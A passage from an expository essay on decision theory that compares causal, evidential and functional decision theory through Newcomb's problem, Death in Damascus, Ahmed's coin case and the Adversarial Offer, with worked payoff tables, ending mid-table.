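# Decision Problems That Reward the Action Not Taken, and What Makes a Counterfactual Legitimate

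## How a decision rule scores actions it will not take

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. Most rules in the field score every available action and then take the one with the highest score. These are called argmax rules, after the mathematical term for the input at which a function reaches its maximum. The score is normally an expected utility. Utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In simple examples, dollars can stand in for utility.

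An argmax rule needs a score for every action, although the agent will take only one. The other scores rest on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent took a given action, whether or not it will. These claims usually cause no trouble. Someone who orders tea, for example, knows well enough what the coffee would have cost. They cause trouble when part of the environment, called a predictor, forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. Suppose a café owner who knows her customers slips a banknote under the coffee cup whenever she expects an order for tea, and under the teacup whenever she expects an order for coffee. The tea drinker is right that there is money under the coffee cup, but if he had been about to order coffee, she would have put it under the teacup.

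### The environment as a function of the action

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the usual procedure, which is to work out the expected utility if the agent took each available action and then select the best. They ask what "if the agent took it" means for a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take only one action, but the procedure also requires a value for worlds in which it takes one of the others. They hold that no satisfactory theory of how to construct such worlds exists yet.

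The recipe looks trivial because it assumes that the environment is a function from actions to outcomes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the assumption with a man playing a video game. The game takes button presses and returns pixels, and the player is not part of it. A function has a value at every input, so a clever enough player could work out what any sequence of presses would do, including the ones he never makes.

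AIXI, an idealised learning agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the purest case. At each step AIXI acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI gives a weight to roughly every environment that a computer program could generate, and takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward under that mixture. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as a "Cartesian dualist", meaning that it acts on the world from outside and nothing that happens in the world can overwrite its policy. No computer can run AIXI, but its hypotheses include only computable worlds. So if the world contains a second AIXI, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, the true environment is not among the hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter review variants that fix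 this, the most promising of which gives the agent and its hypotheses access to the same uncomputable "oracle", but those variants still assume unlimited computing power.

A real agent is part of its world, which may also contain a copy of the agent or someone with a good model of it. The outcome then depends on the agent's action both through what the action causes and through what the copy did or the modeller expected. The two standard decision theories correspond to two readings of "the outcome as a function of the action". One holds the copy's action or the modeller's expectation fixed as the agent's action varies, and the other lets it vary too.

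### The payoff table and two ways to score a row

A payoff table makes the difference exact. It has a row for each action a and a column for each predicted action p. The entry u(a, p) is the agent's payoff if it does a after the predictor forecasts p. The forecast is correct in the diagonal entries. The agent chooses a row without seeing which column applies.

The causal expectation of an action weights each column by the probability that the agent currently gives to that prediction:

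U(a) = Σₚ P(p) · u(a, p)

The conditional expectation weights each column by the probability of that prediction given the news that the agent takes a:

V(a) = Σₚ P(p | a) · u(a, p)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule "take the action with the highest U", and evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule "take the action with the highest V". The two formulas differ only in their weights, which are the same for every row in U but change from row to row in V.

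The causal weights come from modeling the world as a set of equations, each of which fixes one variable from its causes. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines the causal score as the result of deleting the equation that determines the action, setting the action by hand in all the others, and recomputing. This changes the variables causally downstream of the action. The prediction is not downstream, so its probability stays the same. The conditional score is the average utility over the cases in which agents do take action *a*, with all the equations left intact.

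### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to one-box. She has already made her prediction and left.

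| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box (opaque only) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes (opaque and transparent) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The conditional expectations are:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal expectations, let q be the probability that she predicted one-boxing:

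U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

An agent that follows EDT therefore takes one box. An agent that follows CDT takes both, since two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead at every value of q. A good predictor foresees both choices, so the EDT agent usually leaves with $1,000,000 and the CDT agent with $1,000. The CDT agent knows that it is the kind of agent that two-boxes, so its q is close to zero and it values one-boxing, the action it did not take, at close to nothing. That value is correct for the box in front of it but far below what one-boxers usually get.

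The conflict can arise even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that V favours one box as soon as the accuracy exceeds 50.05%. But the accuracy figure must still apply given everything else the agent knows. In Neal's game-show version, the oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. Her classmates are all vocal two-boxers, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. The oracle's 99% record then no longer gives her any reason to expect a million if she takes one box.

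The simple causal formula works only when the table's columns describe things that the action cannot influence, such as the content of a past prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* redraws the table with columns for "right prediction" and "wrong prediction". Applying the formula to that table with fixed weights of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 990,000 and 11,000, which are the evidential numbers. The calculation looks causal, but it is mistaken because the agent's choice affects whether the prediction turns out right.

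Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. One-boxers argue that they end up with more money. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that one can always invent a predictor who pays people for being foolish. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a prize for choosing the alphabetically first option would prove little, but they think Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Causal decision theory does give an agent that can rewrite itself before the prediction a reason to become a one-boxer, because this would affect the prediction.

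EDT has its own awkward case, the smoking lesion. In this imaginary world, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so an agent that maximises V abstains, giving up a pleasure without improving its health. The philosopher Ellery Eells answered that an agent who notices its own craving already has this evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. His defence allows an EDT agent to smoke, but the same reasoning leads it to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent to smoke and still take one box, and their functional decision theory is one of several rival accounts of which counterfactuals an agent should use.

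The second formula is also undefined when the agent is certain that it won't do a, because the conditional probability P(p | a) is P(p and a) divided by P(a), and both are zero. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the probability is defined, but the result is not always sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent is broken and would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The best action therefore gets a low score because the agent would take it only if damaged.

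### When the reward is always on the other action

In Newcomb's problem, the largest payoff in the table, $1,001,000, is off the diagonal, where the prediction is wrong. In a harder class of problems, all the off-diagonal payoffs exceed the diagonal ones. The smallest example has two actions, A and B.

| | Prediction: A | Prediction: B |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $10 |
| Take B | $10 | $0 |

Call an action a best reply to a prediction if no other action has a higher utility in that prediction's column. The best reply to a prediction of A is B, and the best reply to a prediction of B is A, so no action is a best reply to its own prediction. This is true whenever u(B, A) is greater than u(A, A) and u(A, B) is greater than u(B, B).

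Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent is about to take A. It knows this about itself, so it gives probability 0.99 to the prediction A. The causal expectations are then

U(A) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.10

U(B) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.90

and the agent has every causal reason to switch. But if it settles on B instead, the same reasoning gives probability 0.99 to the prediction B, the two scores change places, and A looks better by the same $9.80. The conditional expectations are duller and nearer to what the agent will earn: V(A) and V(B) are both 0.10. An agent that reliably takes A averages ten cents, and so does one that reliably takes B. The $9.90 appears only as the score of whichever action the agent is not going to take.

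In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent does not keep changing its mind in this way. If the predictor expects two-boxing, taking both boxes pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing, so an agent that becomes certain it will two-box has no reason to switch, even though it expects only $1,000. The same holds when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, cooperating has a causal expectation of 2p and defecting 2p + 1, where p is the probability that the copy cooperates, so the agent prefers to defect even when it is certain that its copy will defect too. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) treats the unsettled problems as a separate class, which it calls "decision instability". Neal explains that they are harder to analyse because no action is best under every prediction, so the agent has to assign probabilities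 to the predictions, and those probabilities can change with the action it is considering.

### Dutch books and logical induction

One way to show that a set of attitudes is flawed is to turn them into losing bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. An agent believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51, so it will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. If it buys both, it spends $1.02 and gets back exactly $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such arguments to support the ordinary laws of probability, since betting odds that break those laws always allow a Dutch book. An agent with such odds could still avoid losing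 money by declining to bet, or by never meeting a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it.

Logical induction addresses a different weakness of ordinary probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) note that an agent that reasons this way and knows its own source code must already be certain what it will do, which makes the zero-by-zero problem unavoidable. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces the all-knowing reasoner with a simulated betting market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for it that day. No trading strategy that a computer can generate in a reasonable (polynomial) time may earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This requirement is weaker than the ban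 on Dutch books, because the reasoner can still meet it after losing to a bookmaker who knows a theorem it has not yet proved. The paper constructs an algorithm that meets the requirement. If late digits of π are hard to compute, the algorithm's probability that a given late digit is a 7 settles near 10%. It can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities without running into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it assigns probabilities without choosing any actions.

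## Death in Damascus: a choice that looks wrong once it is made

The best-known unstable problem comes from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which also introduced causal decision theory. The problem is based on an old story, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) quotes their version. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night. The next day Death knocks on his door there and explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

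Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions, and nothing the man does now can alter it. The man dies if he is in the city that Death predicted and lives if he is in the other.

Suppose survival is worth 100 and death 0, and Death's forecast is right 90% of the time, whichever city the man ends up in.

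| | Prediction: Damascus | Prediction: Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

*Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) interprets the entries in such a table for an agent who is certain of the prediction. The entry where action and prediction match is the payoff he will receive, and the other entry in that column is what he would have received if he had acted differently. Both 100s here are hypothetical payoffs of the second kind.

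### Why neither city is ratifiable

Let x be the probability the man gives to his going to Aleppo. He trusts Death's forecast, so his probability that Death predicted Aleppo is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. The causal expectations are therefore

U(Aleppo) = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8x) = 90 − 80x

U(Damascus) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 10 + 80x

The more he expects to go to Aleppo, the worse Aleppo looks. Suppose he starts out 30% confident that he will go. Aleppo then scores 66 and Damascus 34, so he starts to prefer Aleppo. But if this makes him 80% confident of going, he must also think Death is more likely to be there, and now Aleppo scores 26 and Damascus 74. The conditional expectations don't change. V stays at 10 for each city, because whichever he chooses, he has a 10% chance of surviving.

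A choice is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal expectation once the agent is sure of making it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea to bring the verdicts of evidential decision theory closer to those of CDT, and Harper and Paul Weirich later adapted it to CDT. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not, because an agent sure of taking one box still expects $1,000 more from taking both. In Death in Damascus, neither choice is ratifiable. If the man is sure that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo scores 10 and Damascus 90, and if he is sure that he will stay in Damascus, the scores are reversed.

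One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett, is to measure how badly each option fails. They calculate both options' scores on the assumption that the agent chooses the first, then subtract the second score from the first, and do the same for the other option. Each city gets 10 − 90 = −80, so they tie. If the ride to Aleppo lowered that city's score by 1, Aleppo would get 9 − 90 = −81 and Damascus 10 − 89 = −79, so the man should stay in Damascus. That seems sensible, but the philosopher Jack Spencer argues that in some other cases this rule forbids the option with the better prospects.

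### Deliberating until the options tie

Another response is to let the man keep thinking. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in time. He proposed that an agent should raise its probability of taking an action exactly when that action looks better than the status quo, which is the average of the current scores, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to take each action. At x = 0.3, the status quo is 0.3 × 66 + 0.7 × 34 = 43.6. Aleppo scores 66, so x goes up. At x = 0.4, Aleppo still leads by 58 to 42. At x = 0.5, both cities score 50, and he has no reason to adjust x further.

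Armendt notes that continuous adjustment of this kind reaches the tie without swinging back and forth. An agent that adjusts in large steps may overshoot, as the man did when he jumped from 30% to 80%, but it will still settle if its steps shrink suitably over time. The tie need not be at 50%. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, value life at $1,000, make Death a perfect predictor and charge $1 for the journey. Their agent settles at a 50.05% probability of staying.

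James Joyce holds that the man should go through all this before acting because a rational agent uses free information that bears on its choice, and each round of scoring gives him free information about what he is likely to do, and so about where Death is. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent would be at the tie from the start, and he treats the step-by-step process as a way to show that the tie exists. Armendt thinks CDT needs neither requirement. In his view, the man should act on the scores he has when deliberation ends, and it can be reasonable to end it early because thinking takes time.

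They also differ over what to do at the tie. Joyce lets the man pick either city using any tie-breaker he likes, while Harper permits only a fifty-fifty mixture of the two. On Armendt's reading, Arntzenius also favours the mixture, but Levinstein and Soares read him as telling the agent only what to believe. Armendt's practical advice is to "just pick", so that people with messier problems don't have to calculate the exact equilibrium. If the man picks a city, he can foresee that he will regret it. Arntzenius counts this against the choice, but Joyce and Armendt do not.

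However he breaks the tie, the scores are a poor guide to his prospects. Each city has a causal expectation of 50, but if Death's 90% accuracy extends to how the man breaks ties, his chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 10%. Aleppo's score is as high as 50 because the calculation fully counts the occasions when he stays in Damascus and Death comes there, when going to Aleppo would have saved him.

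A bookmaker can profit from this. In *Death in Damascus*, a version on the forum LessWrong, the agent chooses a city and at the same time decides whether to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. A CDT agent that doesn't update its beliefs while choosing buys the ticket, then realises that it is nearly worthless and sells it back for a cent. Deliberating until both cities look equally good would not prevent the purchase, because at a causal survival chance of one half the ticket still looks worth $5.50. The same mistake makes an agent overpay for boxes in the Adversarial Offer.

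When the man's only options are two deadly cities, the overestimate need not harm him by itself, since he has a 10% chance of surviving in either. It matters more when one option is safe. In Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem, an agent may shoot a rival or refrain, and a brain lesion tends to cause both shooting and bad aim. In the version that *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes from Joyce, the target is a despot, and a hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and refraining 0. An agent who is confident she will refrain thinks she probably has a steady hand, which makes shooting attractive. If she becomes confident she will shoot, she expects to miss, and refraining looks better. The options tie when the probability of the lesion is 25%, because 0.25 × (−30) + 0.75 × 10 = 0. If nearly all shooters have the lesion and nearly all refrainers lack it, an agent at this tie shoots about a quarter of the time,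 almost always misses, and averages about −7.5, whereas never shooting would give her 0.

Egan took the case to show that CDT is wrong, since it recommends that Mary, the would-be assassin in his example, shoot. Armendt replies that CDT recommends shooting only while Mary believes she lacks the lesion. Once she expects to shoot, her beliefs change and CDT favours refraining, so Egan is judging the theory by advice based on beliefs she no longer has. This is a fair answer to the charge that CDT simply endorses shooting, but it doesn't explain why an agent should accept a tie-break that loses it 7.5 on average.

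### Dicing with Death

In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed added a third option to the Damascus story. A merchant offers, for a small fee, to toss a coin that decides where the man goes. Death can predict whether the man will accept, but not how the coin will land. The man has a 50% chance of surviving if he buys the toss and a 10% chance if he chooses a city himself. With a fee of 1, the conditional expectations are 49 for the coin and 10 for each city, so an EDT agent buys the toss, as it would at any fee below 40.

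A CDT agent never does. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces Ahmed's proof using four states of the world, one for each combination of Death's location and the coin's result. It can also be put more briefly. Let q be the man's probability that Death is in Aleppo, and c the fee. Then

U(Damascus) = 100q

U(Aleppo) = 100(1 − q)

U(coin) = 50 − c

The coin's score doesn't depend on q, because wherever Death is, a fair toss sends the man to the other city half the time. The two cities' scores always add up to 100, so at least one is 50 or more, and if c is greater than zero, that city scores higher than the coin.

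The proof does not depend on how good Death's forecasts are or how the man deliberates. It holds for every value of q, so the coin never scores highest at any point in his deliberation. Levinstein and Soares get the same result with a coin that costs $1 and a life worth $1,000: the coin scores 499, and one of the cities always scores at least 500. They find it hard to believe that even a committed causal decision theorist would actually turn the coin down.

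### The causalist replies

Lu accepts the proof but denies that buying the coin is the only rational choice. One of his reasons is that the man can randomise for free. If the man can toss a penny of his own or, in Harper's phrase, reason himself "into becoming a chance device", he has a 50% chance of survival without paying the fee.

Whether this works depends on what Death can predict. A blog post that borrows Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, separates four cases. The post assumes a perfect predictor. With a 90% forecast and a fee of 1, the average payoffs are:

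| Death can predict the tie-break | Death can predict the merchant's coin | CDT agent, deliberating to the tie | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 50 | 49 |
| No | Yes | 50 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 49 |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 |

So CDT does better whenever Death cannot predict the tie-break, but only because the table includes no free way for the EDT agent to randomise. If that agent could choose to rely on its own unpredictable tie-break, it would do so and also average 50. In Ahmed's case, Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin, so the free method fails even though Death does not punish randomising. Weirich goes further and imagines a Death who notices any attempt to randomise and comes to wherever the man is. Armendt calls such rules a restrictive outside constraint on the man's options.

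Lu doubts that any predictor could foresee the man's choice. If Death predicts from the man's past behaviour, he has no data on a meeting as strange as this. If Death simulates the man's reasoning, the simulation will reach the fifty-fifty tie and stop, since the man has no reason to prefer either city. Neither argument is strong. Something in the man breaks the tie, and a complete enough simulation would include it. Levinstein and Soares describe a "pseudo-random" mental coin: the agent can see no pattern in it, but Death can predict it. A computer program that breaks ties with a random-number generator is in the same position if someone else has a copy of the program and the generator's starting value.

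Death does not need to be uncannily accurate. At a fee of 1, the coin gives the better average payoff once his accuracy on unaided choices exceeds 51%. He does need to know something about the man's choice that the man does not. This kind of advantage also limits attempts to make the two decision theories agree. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* takes a deliberational method that Simon Huttegger had used to reconcile EDT and CDT and extends it to unstable problems. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huttegger grants that the theories may still disagree in Newcomb's problem if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

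Lu also tries to explain away the wish to buy the coin. Suppose a penalty taker faces a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots by reading the kicker's muscles and face. A gadget can randomise the direction of the kick at the last instant, but using it leaves a small scar. The kicker should use it, and CDT recommends this too, because pressing the button changes what the goalkeeper can learn. Now suppose the goalkeeper picks a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes, and still saves 99%. Lu thinks the gadget is now useless and that people who want Ahmed's coin are confusing the two goalkeepers.

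But if the second goalkeeper's record is real, kickers who choose a side themselves score once in a hundred, and those who use the gadget score half the time. Someone who would buy the merchant's coin has no reason not to use the gadget. Lu concedes that causal decision theorists will fare badly if the case is genuine, and compares it to one in which a demon punishes anyone who deliberates as CDT requires. Death, however, looks for people where he expects them to be, whatever rule they follow.

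The most interesting reply denies that CDT leads the man to the tie. According to *Dicing with death*, an agent should stay undecided only if this is at least as good as each of its options. If Death can foresee the tie-break, being undecided gives the man only a 10% chance of survival, so its value is 10, and going straight to either city looks better, at 50. Being sure to buy the coin is also unstable. Death's location is then unrelated to where the coin will send the man, so going straight to one of the cities scores at least 50 against the coin's 49. CDT therefore endorses none of the man's possible states of mind, because in each one he has a reason to leave it.

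The post's author, who supports CDT, finds this a little awkward and suggests that the theory might need another rule for such cases. One candidate is to compare what the man can expect in each state of mind. Deciding to buy the coin is best on that measure, and the rule would save his life more often. It would also mean choosing by V whenever U gives no stable answer, because the value of having decided on an action, given everything the decision indicates about Death, is the action's conditional expectation.

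Causalists have also attributed some related puzzles to risk-aversion. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon defends CDT this way against other examples but grants that risk-aversion cannot fully explain Ahmed's example. Solomon also calls the right response to pure instability an open problem.

### What functional decision theory changes

An FDT agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death's prediction depends on this output, so the agent does not imagine reaching Aleppo while Death waits in Damascus. It would die in either city, and fleeing would also cost $1, so it stays. Deciding to stay gives it no new reason to flee.

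When both cities are equally deadly and travel is free, FDT doesn't help the man survive. If the forecast is 90% accurate, FDT gives each city a score of 10, the same as EDT, and he may go to either. He doesn't keep changing his mind, and he won't pay for a survival ticket on the assumption that his chances are even, but he still dies nine times out of ten.

FDT helps when a better option is available. Its agent buys Ahmed's coin, since 49 is more than 10. Levinstein and Soares add a case without randomising, which they consider a more general counterexample to CDT. Death is again a perfect predictor, but the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. The climb costs $1,001, and someone who dies there gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501.

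| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities pay more than the mountain in every column. A CDT agent therefore never climbs, whatever it believes about Death and however long it deliberates, and ends up with $0. An FDT agent compares the three cases in which Death is right, climbs, and gets $500. A causalist can reply that anyone on the mountain would have been better off in either city. That is true if Death would have been in the same place whatever the agent chose, which is the assumption in dispute.

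An EDT agent climbs too, so neither Olympus nor the coin favours FDT over EDT. FDT also needs an account of what would be true if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not give, and Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that no full theory of this exists. *Death in Damascus* considers an updateless version of FDT. An agent using it would first need to know how Death decides whom to warn, which the story does not specify. Death cannot warn everyone who is about to die, because some people would die if they stayed in Damascus but would flee to safety if he spoke to them. Whether the man hears the warning may therefore depend on what he would do after hearing it.

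## The Adversarial Offer: money in the box the buyer leaves

The man in Damascus had no free way out, so CDT's overestimate of his chances often made no difference. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the agent can decline to buy at no cost. CDT recommends buying anyway, and the seller profits.

In their Adversarial Offer, a seller has two boxes, B1 and B2, and charges $1 for either. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer values money linearly, and he has no coin or other random device whose result she cannot foresee. After subtracting the price, the payoffs are:

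| | Prediction: B1 | Prediction: B2 | Prediction: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

### Why CDT recommends buying

The seller can expect the buyer to take at most one box, so she leaves at most one box empty. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted B1, B2 and neither. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, and likewise for B2:

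P(money in B1) = 1 − p₁

P(money in B2) = 1 − p₂

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. One of them must therefore be at least one half, and that box has an expected content of at least $1.50. With the price subtracted, the causal expectations are

U(B1) = 3(1 − p₁) − 1 = 2 − 3p₁

U(B2) = 2 − 3p₂

U(neither) = 0

and at least one box scores $0.50 or more. Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, CDT has him buy.

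The seller's accuracy appears nowhere in this derivation. It does appear in the conditional expectations. If the buyer takes a box, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw this and left it empty, so

V(B1) = V(B2) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

and V(neither) is 0. He pays $1 for a box that holds $0.75 on average. A seller who deals with a thousand such buyers takes in $1,000 and parts with about $750. EDT and FDT agents keep their dollar.

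Suppose the buyer starts with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and p₀ = 0.1. He expects to gain $0.20 from B1 and $1.10 from B2, so he buys B2. He then concludes from his own choice that the seller probably predicted B2, so he now values his box at 75 cents and agrees with the seller about the deal.

The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy. A CDT buyer always takes one of the two boxes, so she would be right half the time by guessing at random, and any accuracy above that can earn her a profit. At 51% accuracy, she could put $2.02 instead of $3 in the box she expects him to leave. He would still expect to gain at least one cent from the better box, so he would buy it, and she would pay out on average 0.49 × $2.02, or about 99 cents, for each dollar she takes. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where most people follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. They cite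 an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can say that the opaque box was already empty, so the two-boxer did as well as he could. That defence is weaker here because the buyer could have kept his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a predictor who merely rewards a rival theory has no general way to make an agent hand over money when it could leave without losing any. They also think this case matters more in practice, because anyone who can predict CDT agents has a reason to sell them boxes, while nobody has much reason to stage Newcomb's problem and give away a million dollars.

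### Paying to avoid Tuesday's choice

The buyer in the single sale loses only on average, since he finds $3 a quarter of the time. The two sides disagree about which average to use, so a certain loss would be stronger evidence. Letting the buyer return his box for a small fee would not create one if he knows about the return offer in advance, because he can foresee that he will use it and so has no reason to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead make the extra offer before the sale.

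The seller makes her prediction on Sunday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. If he declines, he faces the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday.

On Monday the buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy one of the boxes, though he may not know which. He is not yet choosing a box, so he forecasts his purchase as an onlooker would and gives whichever box he buys a 25% chance of containing $3. Declining the Monday offer is worth −$0.25 to him and accepting it −$0.20, so he pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, even though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

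Paying is sensible given what he knows about himself. The trouble comes from the rule he will use on Tuesday, since an agent that followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too.

Several assumptions make the loss a diachronic Dutch book, meaning one spread over time. The buyer knows all the rules from the start, so neither offer surprises him. The prediction is already fixed on Monday and does not cover whether he will pay the fee. He cannot bind himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. If he could, he would never pay the fee, since committing to refuse the boxes would leave him 20 cents better off. (He might well commit to buying a box instead, and go back to losing 25 cents on average.) He still has no unpredictable way to randomise. Finally, the bookmaker in a Dutch book is not supposed to know more than the agent, and this seller does. Oesterheld and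 Conitzer solve this by having an independent predictor fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed, so that the seller knows no more than the buyer about what is inside.

A causalist may answer that an agent's preferences can reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to be committed to one box before the predictor has examined the agent, but taking both boxes afterwards. When both boxes are transparent, EDT recommends a commitment to one-boxing before the agent sees the contents, but two-boxing afterwards. In between, the CDT agent loses its causal influence over the prediction, and the EDT agent learns what is in the boxes. Nothing like this happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday. He judges the purchase differently only because it has become his present choice.

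One proposed repair, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, has the buyer follow on Tuesday the plan he would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the fee, but it does not help in the single sale, which has no earlier decision point. It also makes irrelevant events matter. If an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint the day before a predictor examines the agent for Newcomb's problem, the agent will one-box, because one-boxing was the better plan at the time of the peppermint decision. Without the peppermint decision, the same agent would take both boxes. And if the buyer's wife makes the Monday decision about their joint account, it is unclear whose plan he should follow.

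### The versions by Armstrong, Spencer and Ahmed

Several people found cases like this independently. Stuart Armstrong's version is a repeated game in which the player says "zero", says "one" or leaves. If the predictor foresaw the word, the player loses 1 and plays again. Otherwise the player wins 3 and the game ends. For at least one of the words, the causal probability that the predictor did not foresee it is one half or more, so saying that word scores at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, while leaving scores 0. But a player who keeps playing against a near-perfect predictor loses 1 in almost every round.

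Armstrong's version adds that experience need not help. A long losing record shows how good the predictor is, but the causal formula gives that record no weight in comparing the two words. But the score of 1 covers only the current round. At even odds, a player who expected a loss now to be followed by two more before stopping would value playing at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1 − 2) = 0. A player who expected more losses than that would leave. Players lose endlessly only if they look just one round ahead or keep expecting to stop after the next round.

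Spencer's version, the Frustrater, which he devised with Ian Wells, replaces the option to refuse with an envelope containing $40. The agent may take the envelope, box A or box B. The boxes hold $100 between them. If the predictor expected the agent to take one box, all the money is in the other, and if she expected the envelope, each box holds $50. The causal expected values of A and B always add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more. That exceeds the envelope's $40, so CDT never recommends the envelope. Against a very reliable predictor, an agent who follows CDT almost always picks an empty box.

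In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer then lets the agent choose between two rooms. The first pays $35 and the second contains the Frustrater. A CDT agent knows that it would probably leave the second room with nothing, so it takes the $35, even though it knows the second room contains an envelope with $40. Spencer also considers a less reliable predictor. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the predictor expected it to take the envelope and a 40% chance for each box, and that a prediction of either box is right 80% of the time. The agent then expects $26 from the second room and still stays out. Spencer argues that this violates a principle causalists should accept, that a rational agent prefers a decision with an option sure to pay some amount to a decision in which every option pays less. The principle applies only to agents who trust themselves to choose well.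 A person with a known habit of choosing badly may be right to stay out, but Spencer argues that a perfectly rational agent should not need to protect itself this way.

He thinks that someone can exploit even rational agents over time, so he does not rest his case on the exploitability of CDT agents alone. His example is a variation on one of Ahmed's problems. A transparent box contains $10. An opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if she expected the agent to take both. Before opening the opaque box, the agent must also bet on whether she was right. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

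| | Opaque box: $50 | Opaque box: −$50 |
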